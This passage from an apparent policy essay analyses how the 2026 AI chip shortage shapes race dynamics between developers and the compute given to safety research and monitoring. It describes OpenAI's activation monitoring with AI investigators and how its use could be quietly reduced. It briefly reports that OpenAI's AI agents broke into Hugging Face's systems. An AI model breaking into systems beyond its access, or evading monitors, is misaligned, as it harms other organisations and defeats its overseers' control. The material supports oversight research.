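These contracts should produce fewer inflated orders than the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, when customers could order from several suppliers and cancel later. If a company needs 100 units and orders 125 from Micron on the new terms, it has to pay for all 125. But the contracts also make it more expensive to slow down, because a company that has promised to buy memory until 2030 still has to pay if it decides in 2028 to develop AI more cautiously. It could use the chips to serve customers, so the contract puts more pressure on it to keep its data centres busy than to train larger models.

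### Chips as a national resource

Governments have also begun to treat chips as something to keep from rivals. In May 2026 CNAS called chip allocation "zero-sum", arguing that every chip exported to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies. The American rule allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China rests on the same idea, since exporters must certify that the sales won't take capacity away from the American market. CNAS doubts that anyone can honestly certify this, because the H200 needs the same scarce wafers, memory and packaging as newer chips.

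An H200 carries 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and Nvidia's B300 carries 288, according to Epoch AI, so when memory is the bottleneck, exporting two H200s leaves American buyers with about one fewer B300. Over several years, sales to China could give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, but that matters little now because they already have more orders than they can fill.

Fixed supply makes it more attractive to deny chips to a rival. A country's lead grows by one chip if it buys a newly made chip, but by two if it gets a chip that would otherwise have gone to its rival. However, CNAS doesn't want to restrict exports to allies, because most of those chips go to data centres that American companies build abroad.

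The American government has done less about how fast companies use their chips. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development.

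### A race in which teams give up safety

The best-known model of an AI race is by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. The model works as follows:

- There are *n* teams, and each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
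- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first.
- With probability *s* this AI is safe. Otherwise there is a disaster, which leaves every team with a pay-off of 0.
- If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much they mind losing.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, even its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. However, it would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. This costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at:

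*s* = μ/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

When all the capabilities are public, only the gap between the two best teams, Δ, matters. Suppose that Δ is 0.2 and *e* is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.3, and it would, because an almost 30 percent chance of a safe AI is better than the zero it gets from losing. The leader can prevent this only by reducing its own safety to 0.2, since the second team would then have to give up all safety to catch up. In general, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the teams minded losing only half as much, the leader would choose 0.4.

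The table gives the probability of a disaster when *e* is 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. μ measures how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. At μ = 1, a team that abandons all precautions gains as much as it would by going from the lowest capability to the highest, and at μ = 10 it gains a tenth as much.

| μ | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
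|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

The risk falls in every column as capability matters more. Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is when μ = 10 and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

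The risk is always lowest when teams don't know any team's capabilities. Whether public or private knowledge is riskier depends on how much teams mind losing. With two teams, *e* at 0.5 and μ at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if capabilities are private and 67 percent if they are public.

### If chips decide who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss chips, so applying their model to a shortage is an inference that assumes a team with more chips is more capable. If every team knows the others' capabilities and *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead causes a disaster 80 percent of the time. If the leader gets most of the new chips and its lead grows to 0.6, the risk falls to 40 percent. If the second team gets them and closes the gap, the leader gives up all precautions. On this reading, a shortage reduces corner-cutting if it widens the lead and increases corner-cutting if it narrows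 the lead.

It also follows that having fewer competitors is not always safer. When capabilities are public, the leader considers only the second-place team, so a shortage changes the leader's choice a great deal if it ruins that team but not if it drives a distant fifth company out of business.

The 2026 contracts seem to favour large companies over small ones more than they favour any one of the leaders. Samsung has signed contracts with its five main data centre customers, believed in the industry to be Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, and is close to signing with five AI customers. One person told The Korea Times that suppliers don't want to "pick a horse" in the AI race and back the wrong one. If suppliers keep dividing their output this way, the shortage will shut out newcomers but leave the leading developers close together. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, that outcome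 does little to reduce the risk.

American export controls have widened the gap in compute between the United States and China. But a leading American developer's closest rival is usually another American developer, and the model implies that the closest rival determines how much safety a developer gives up.

### When developers buy their capability

Teams in this model get their capability by chance, while AI developers buy much of theirs. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a race model in which each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Performance *p* and safety *s*, which here means the odds that the developer causes no disaster, depend on the compute used for each:

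*p* ∝ *X*ₚ^β

*s* ∝ *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ)

The number θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. When the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose, for example, that α and β are both 0.5 and a price rise makes a developer halve both uses of compute. If θ is 2, its odds of causing no disaster rise by 41 percent, because the weaker AI is much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by 16 percent. Nobody has a good estimate of θ for advanced AI, so we can't use the model to determine whether the high memory prices of 2026 make development safer.

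Jensen and colleagues' results for unequal developers mostly support the inference about uneven chips. When better performance makes safety much harder to achieve, helping the weaker developer catch up leads both to cut corners on safety. If one developer gets compute cheaply enough, a disaster becomes very unlikely, because its competitors can hardly compete and it can spend freely on safety. But a small discount for one developer often makes a disaster more likely, because it uses some of the extra compute to improve performance, so a modest advantage in chips may be more dangerous than no advantage.

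### How a shortage could raise the stakes

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose how careful to be, but the model doesn't cover when the AI arrives. Gan models speed directly. Each company chooses how much of its compute to use for making AI more capable during the period when AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human experts in every field. Reaching that level earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize. A disaster at any company hurts all of them, so each one bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates.

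| Companies | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from an example by the AI Futures Project, then adjusted the model to reproduce them when three companies are racing. The other rows therefore illustrate how competition changes speed and are not forecasts.

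Each added company in Gan's model also brings its own compute, but in a shortage the companies would have to share a fixed amount. Gan cites a study by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more competitors shifts those resources towards speed.

Who wins Gan's prize depends only on the gaps between companies' arrival dates. A shortage that delays every company by six months therefore changes neither their chances of winning nor how much each gains by getting ahead. A company that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level.

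A shortage could make this head start more valuable. When chips are plentiful, a company that falls behind can catch up by buying more, but if all the chips are under contract until 2030, an early lead may last. When Gan doubles the weight of a head start, three racing companies get through the period in 15 months instead of 18. A company with a secure lead may race less hard, but the prospect of such a lead can make every company race harder beforehand.

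### What rivals can see

A chip factory or a large data centre takes years to build and shows up in satellite images, so a leading developer can be fairly sure that no rival will triple its computing capacity within the next few months. This gives the leader some room to slow down, although a rival could still overtake it with better software, since companies can hide new algorithms.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this visibility increases risk, since teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing. Jensen and colleagues, however, cite a later study that found that revealing capabilities reduces risk unless losing is very damaging and cutting corners almost guarantees a win. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that advance under a shared risk of disaster. According to Gan, it found that hidden capabilities make it harder for the companies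 to keep to a slower pace.

One reason for the difference is that the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model choose only once, so none can slow down on condition that the others do the same. Real developers release new AI models every few months and can respond to one another, which makes visible chips more useful for keeping an agreement than that model implies.

In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. Anthropic's six-week training delay shows that a developer will sometimes slow down even when it is in a close race and short of chips, at least if it can keep using its chips for other work.

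### Racing for chips and reaching transformative AI

Companies can compete fiercely for chips without bringing transformative AI nearer, because until new factories open, higher bids only change who gets the existing supply.

Some of the money goes to higher prices rather than more chips. In spring 2026 Microsoft expected to invest $190 billion during the year and attributed $25 billion of this to higher prices for chips and other components. A Bank of America analyst quoted by Lichtenberg estimates that memory takes about 35 percent of spending on AI infrastructure. If all memory became 60 percent more expensive, as Micron's DRAM did in a single quarter, a company with a fixed budget could build about 17 percent less.

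The distribution of chips can still change when transformative AI arrives. Suppose two equally capable developers have 50 chips each, and one outbids the other until it has 90. If the pace of research rises with the square root of research compute, as Gan assumes, the winner now advances 34 percent faster and the loser 55 percent more slowly. The first transformative AI would probably arrive sooner, even though the total number of chips is the same. This complicates the case for an uneven distribution, because a leader with a secure margin has less reason to cut corners but can also move faster, and it may choose not to use the margin to slow down.

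Higher prices eventually lead to more chips. Micron raised its planned investment for the 2026 financial year from $25 billion to $27 billion and projected $45 billion for the next. It expects the first wafers from a new factory in Idaho in mid-2027 and has sped up construction of a second there, which it plans to open in late 2028. The long contracts probably help by reducing memory makers' risk of ending up with idle factories, and an AI company's promise to buy may matter more to them than its offer of money.

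SK Hynix has plenty of money to invest. Its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion), about twice the minimum it planned to invest in the whole year (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Its investment did rise by about a third from 2025. By late October, however, its shares had lost half their value since the summer because investors feared that AI spending would slow, and such fears can make a manufacturer hesitate to invest.

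The effect on the date of transformative AI would probably be modest. If racing for chips led manufacturers to build enough factories to give the world a fifth more AI compute than otherwise, the world would reach any given amount of compute about ten weeks sooner, assuming compute grows 2.5-fold a year. The extra compute would also have to come before transformative AI to affect the date, and most of the factories companies are ordering now won't open until 2028 or later.

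### Brakes that come with speed

Very fast progress may also slow itself down. Leicht's *Homeostatic AI Progress*, a response to forecasts such as the AI 2027 scenario, compares AI development to a self-regulating system in which faster progress strengthens the forces that hold it back.

One of these forces acts inside the companies. A developer with a very popular product has to hire people for marketing, legal work and reliability, and Leicht expects this hiring to make the developer less inventive. Smaller, more inventive companies are unlikely to replace the established ones, because the established ones have contracts for most of the scarce chips. Leicht considers this the weakest of the forces.

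Compute matters more because a shortage of it can slow research. If AI suddenly becomes much more useful, customer demand rises faster than the supply of chips, so developers have to move chips from research to serving customers. An AI agent that can work for twice as long, and that people use twice as often, needs four times the compute. If chips were plentiful, developers could buy enough for both research and customers.

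Research and customers compete for compute inside AI companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that the company's most intense internal conversations were about how to divide its compute (quoted by CNAS). A developer in a close race might be tempted to protect its research and neglect its customers. Leicht doubts that it could do this for long, since investors will want results before they pay for ever larger data centres.

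Despite this conflict, AI progress sped up in 2026. Leicht had doubted that AI would do much to accelerate AI research, but METR's findings about Anthropic suggest that it already does. Leicht also accepts that the argument won't convince anyone who expects software to improve itself rapidly. Serving customers also earns the money for the next chips. The compute brake can therefore slow research for a year or two, but the revenue from customers can then help pay for more research once the new factories open.

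The remaining brake is political opposition. Leicht expects sudden job losses and the strangeness of AI to turn voters against it, and politicians to respond with restrictions. Weaving machines arrived quickly and caused riots, while farming mechanised slowly enough for people to move to other work. With fewer chips, AI would take over jobs more gradually, so a shortage would probably weaken this opposition even as it limited compute further.

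## How shortages change the balance between capability and safety work

A chip shortage could provide some of the extra time that people who want to slow AI development are seeking. Safety work includes research into making AI systems behave as intended, tests for dangerous abilities, and monitoring of models in use. During a shortage, people doing this work may have more months before AI reaches a dangerous level, but fewer chips to use each month. Their employers may also give them a larger or smaller share of the available chips.

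### Time and compute on the way to a given capability

Suppose a dangerous level of capability takes ten times a developer's present compute, and better algorithms play no part. One unit of compute is the work that today's chips do in a year. If compute starts at 1 and grows at a logarithmic rate *g*, the total that the developer uses on the way to 10 is:

total = (10 − 1) / *g*

If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, *g* is ln 2.5, or about 0.92, and the developer uses about 9.8 units in two and a half years. If a shortage halves *g*, compute grows 1.6-fold a year, and the developer uses 19.6 units in five years. A safety team with a constant 5 percent share then gets 0.98 units instead of 0.49, and has twice as long to use them. The shortage reduces the team's total compute only if the team's share falls by more than half.

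On any given date, however, the team has fewer chips. After two and a half years of slow growth, it has used only 0.24 units. That would matter a great deal if a rival with plenty of chips were about to build the dangerous system, because the shortage would then give the safety team no extra time.

A one-off loss gives safety work much less additional compute. If an accident destroys half of the developer's chips at the start and growth then resumes at 2.5-fold a year, the developer reaches its goal nine months later and the total rises by 6 percent, to 10.4 units. Cutting the safety share from 5 to 4.7 percent would cancel that gain. The same accident just before the developer reached its goal would raise the total to 15.3 units, because the developer would repeat nine months of growth with far more chips than after the early accident.

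The results also change if capability depends on something other than the compute in use at the time.

| What sets the level of capability | Yearly growth of compute | Years to the goal | Units used on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in use | 2.5-fold | 2.5 | 9.8 |
| Compute in use | 1.6-fold | 5.0 | 19.6 |
| Compute in use, with half lost at the start | 2.5-fold | 3.3 | 10.4 |
| All compute used so far | 1.6-fold | 3.7 | 9.8 |
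| Software progress that needs no extra chips | 1.6-fold | 2.5 | 4.7 |

If capability depends on all the compute used so far, transformative AI arrives once 9.8 units have been used, however long that takes. A shortage then gives safety researchers more time but no more compute, and they get less compute if their share falls. If software alone determines when transformative AI arrives, a shortage leaves them with about half the compute they would otherwise have had and no extra time.

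Most forecasters expect software progress to matter but also to require chips. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to research compute to the power 0.45. If a developer's research compute halves while its research labour stays constant, the same progress takes 37 percent longer and uses 32 percent less compute in total. The doubling in the first example is therefore a favourable case for safety work.

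Whether a longer wait makes up for fewer chips depends on how much safety research needs them. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that half of what a safety team normally learns takes no dedicated compute, since a company also learns from studying the models it already runs. The other half rises with the square root of the team's share of compute. Because Gan's formula uses the share rather than the amount, its result doesn't fall when the whole company has fewer chips. If we apply the formula to the amount instead, a team with half the compute and 37 percent more time learns about 17 percent more. If all of its learning needed compute, it would learn about 3 percent less. Gan chose the even split as an illustration, and nobody has measured the actual split.

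### How much compute safety research gets

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety in July 2023. It pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team called Superalignment, which was to find ways of controlling AI more intelligent than people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that about six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to that amount. A later *New Yorker* report, summarised by Tech Brew, put the team's share at about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. OpenAI dissolved the team of about 25 people in May 2024.

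The pledge was vague. According to one of Kahn's sources, OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the last year. All of the sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly when he left that the team had sometimes struggled for compute.

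OpenAI also promised a share of the compute it had in 2023, which soon became a small part of its total. Epoch AI estimates that a fifth of the company's capacity at the end of 2023 was about 21,000 H100s, or 1.2 percent of what it had two years later. The pledge may have covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the share larger.

Anthropic gave a more precise figure in September 2026, when it introduced compute allocation as one of three public measures of AI development. It estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research and development took about 70 percent of Anthropic's compute, safety work used about 4 percent of the total. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent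 of 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. Four percent of that would be at least 45,000 H100s, more than twice what OpenAI's pledge seems to have promised.

One week of data is too little to tell whether the share is rising or falling, and that week may have been unusual, for example if the company was testing a model before release. Gan cites Bengio and colleagues, who called in 2024 for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A third would be more than five times Anthropic's figure, although a budget covers staff as well as chips.

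Other estimates of how AI companies use compute don't separate safety from other work. Epoch AI divides OpenAI's compute between research and customers, and finds that research had a larger share in 2024 than in 2025. If safety's share of research compute stayed the same, its share of the total fell. Denain and Wu separate final training runs from the rest of research spending, which came to $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024, but that remainder combines safety research with experiments meant to improve capability. These estimates also don't give safety shares for Google DeepMind, Meta or the Chinese developers.

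Even with good records, it is hard to decide which work counts as safety. OpenAI is improving the reward models that score an AI model's behaviour during training so that they detect unsafe behaviour better, but the same work could make the model more useful. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. In their invented example of the disclosures they want companies to publish, other research gets 4 percent of compute and filters against misuse get another 4 percent. A company that counted every project that improves both as safety would report a much higher safety share for the same work.

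Larsen and Dean propose that companies log and classify every job on their chips and let an independent auditor check the result. Chips are easier to audit than ideas, and Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Without an audit, a company short of chips could relabel projects to keep its reported share of safety compute steady.

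Safety research can grow even as its share of compute spending falls. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that compute spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At fourfold growth, a safety team's compute budget rises as long as its share falls by less than 75 percent in a year. If a shortage slows growth to 1.8-fold, the budget shrinks once the share falls by more than 44 percent.

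### What companies cut when chips run short

CNAS points out that a company loses revenue or future capability if it limits customers' use, cuts research or trains smaller models. Safety research is easier to cut, because a company can postpone much of it without losing a customer that month.

OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team fits this account. The company reviewed compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more chips between reviews. Kahn's sources said executives routinely turned down the team's requests. They also said that when Sutskever stopped working there, the team lost the only person with enough influence to win such arguments. Some said the problem became worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, in which Sutskever took part, while another said it had existed from the start.

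OpenAI, by contrast, put safety work first during a shortage in the summer of 2026. After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, it required much stricter isolation for risky research, and for some weeks it had few computing environments that met the new standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that the company was moving safety and alignment work into those environments first, while many other jobs remained paused. This is limited evidence of what OpenAI would do in an ordinary chip shortage, because it was responding to a security failure and was getting a lot of attention.

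The more AI agents are used, the more compute it takes to monitor them. OpenAI's system checks a model's internal activity at every token it produces and passes suspicious cases to AI investigators that need much more compute. The company estimates that this takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the work being monitored. At that rate, a company with 120 chips can run agents on all of them without monitoring, or run agents on 100 and use the other 20 to monitor them. It can buy extra chips for monitoring when they are plentiful, but in a shortage, monitoring uses chips that could have served customers or research.

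OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For its more capable Astra model, the requirement covers any use with tools. A fixed rule protects monitoring better than a quarterly budget does, because nobody can run the model without the check. But a company could still save compute by sending fewer suspicious cases to the compute-intensive investigators, which outsiders would struggle to notice.

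The total compute OpenAI uses for safety monitoring is unknown because the company didn't disclose what share of its compute it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out. If the monitored work took a quarter of the company's compute, monitoring would take another 5 percent, about as much as Anthropic's safety research. Published figures also don't show how much compute companies use to test models before release, so it is impossible to tell whether they shortened those tests when chips became scarce in 2026.

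A company or regulator that wanted to protect safety work could take compute for it from customers or from capability research. Gan compares these options using the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month period of fast progress with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At the start, capability research has 50 percent of compute, customers 45 percent and safety 5 percent. Taking compute from customers doesn't delay the AI. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the value they would have received over the 18 months, safety research can have almost 15 percent of compute throughout. Spending more of the extra compute early, when it can reduce more of the later danger, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51 percent.

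Taking compute from capability research also gives safety researchers more time. In Gan's scenario, halving its share of compute delays the end of the period by 4.1 months if compute doubles every six months, but by 7.5 months if compute doesn't grow. The company catches up more slowly when it gets fewer new chips, so the same cut gives safety researchers more time during a shortage, but also makes customers wait longer for better models.

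Gan finds that whether taking safety compute from customers or from capability research sacrifices less value depends on how much of the compute freed at the end of the period can serve customers. If customers' share after the period would be below 63.5 percent, taking some compute from research is worthwhile. Customers lose more value with each additional chip taken from them, so a shortage that has already forced a company to limit its customers strengthens the case for taking safety compute from capability research. These figures follow from assumed risks and returns to safety research, so the direction of the effects is more useful than the percentages.

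### Researchers outside the companies

University researchers and independent testers can check companies' claims about their own models, but they usually rent compute with fixed grants. If the rental price rises by 30 percent, as it did early in 2026, the same grant pays for 23 percent fewer chip-hours. Large AI companies can pay more and pass some of the cost on to customers. CNAS warns that rising prices could leave academics unable to afford the computing they need for basic research.

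Competition for the remaining chips may also get worse if the leading developers take a much larger share of the world's AI compute, as Epoch AI thinks they could. Researchers can study open-weight models without a developer's permission, but they still need enough chips to run and modify them. They can do some work, such as designing a test, with small models or older chips, but they then depend on a company to run the test on its best model.

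As a remedy, CNAS proposes more money for the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that gives researchers access to computing power, data and other support. Congress approved $30 million to continue it through the 2026 fiscal year, while five large technology companies planned to invest about $690 billion, roughly 23,000 times as much.

$30 million would rent about 1,700 H100s for a year at $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed in 2024. If the price were 30 percent higher, it would rent about 1,300, a small fraction of what Anthropic alone seems to use for safety research. Only part of the compute would go to safety, because the programme also supports general AI research and scientists in other fields who use AI. CNAS bases its case on innovation and doesn't propose reserving any compute for safety.

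More funding wouldn't create more chips during a shortage, but the programme is so small that even a hundredfold increase would take few chips from companies. Granting researchers chip-hours instead of dollars would protect them from further price rises, provided the government had reserved the capacity in advance.

### Whether safety work can use the extra time

Many people inside AI companies want more time for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up, and must use the time wisely. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that the world may need the option to gain time to address risks, improve security and strengthen oversight.

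One objection is that some safety research can't be done until more capable models exist. Researchers can't study how an AI system evades a good monitor until a system can do so, and AI companies hope that more capable models will do much of the safety research themselves. On this view, a year of safety research with today's models is less useful than a month with the last model before the dangerous one. Gan excludes this possibility from the main scenario by assuming that early knowledge remains just as useful for more capable AI.

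The objection applies more to a one-off loss than to lasting slow growth. In the first example above, the final doubling of compute takes nine months at 2.5-fold annual growth and 18 months at half the logarithmic rate, so researchers get twice as long with the most capable models too. If half the chips are lost earlier and growth then resumes, the final doubling still takes nine months, and all the extra time comes while AI is weaker.

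Much of the other preparation doesn't need the most capable models. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap names four areas that have to improve quickly: security against theft and sabotage, safeguards against misuse, alignment and public policy. OpenAI's engineers spent weeks isolating research systems from the internet, and could have done much of that work before there was a model that made it urgent. Evaluators can also build tests and agree on standards ahead of time, though they will have to revise them as AI changes.

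Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions have moved far more slowly than AI, which took four years to go from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at leading AI companies. If a shortage delayed AI by a year, that could be enough time for a legislature to pass a law it would otherwise have debated too late. But legislators may also feel less urgency if the shortage makes AI progress look slow.

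The usefulness of a delay also depends on its length. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Lifland also doubts that a year or two is enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. Larsen and Dean expect their proposed limit on capability research to gain about a year. They think this is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking control, and would use the time to put stronger rules in place. Most delays from chip shortages seem likely to last about a year or less.

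Slower progress can also increase exposure to danger. A company that runs a risky model for two years gives it twice as many opportunities to cause harm as one that replaces it after a year. Gan assumes that half of the danger in the main scenario comes from time spent at each level of capability, and the other half from each step to a higher level. Slower progress increases only the first kind of danger, and it gives safety researchers more time to reduce both.

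In that scenario, each month of safety work at the usual share of compute reduces all later danger by about 8 percent, which easily outweighs the longer exposure. But Gan chose that rate to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that requiring strong evidence of safety would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, and modeled the requirement as a 12-month pause at the start. The results can't be evidence that extra time is very useful, because that assumption is built into the model. There are no data on how quickly safety research reduces the risk from AI more capable than today's.

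A company that slows down deliberately can plan how to use the time, as Anthropic did when it moved staff to safety projects during its training delay. A company that can't get chips may instead assign its best engineers to making its models cheaper to run.
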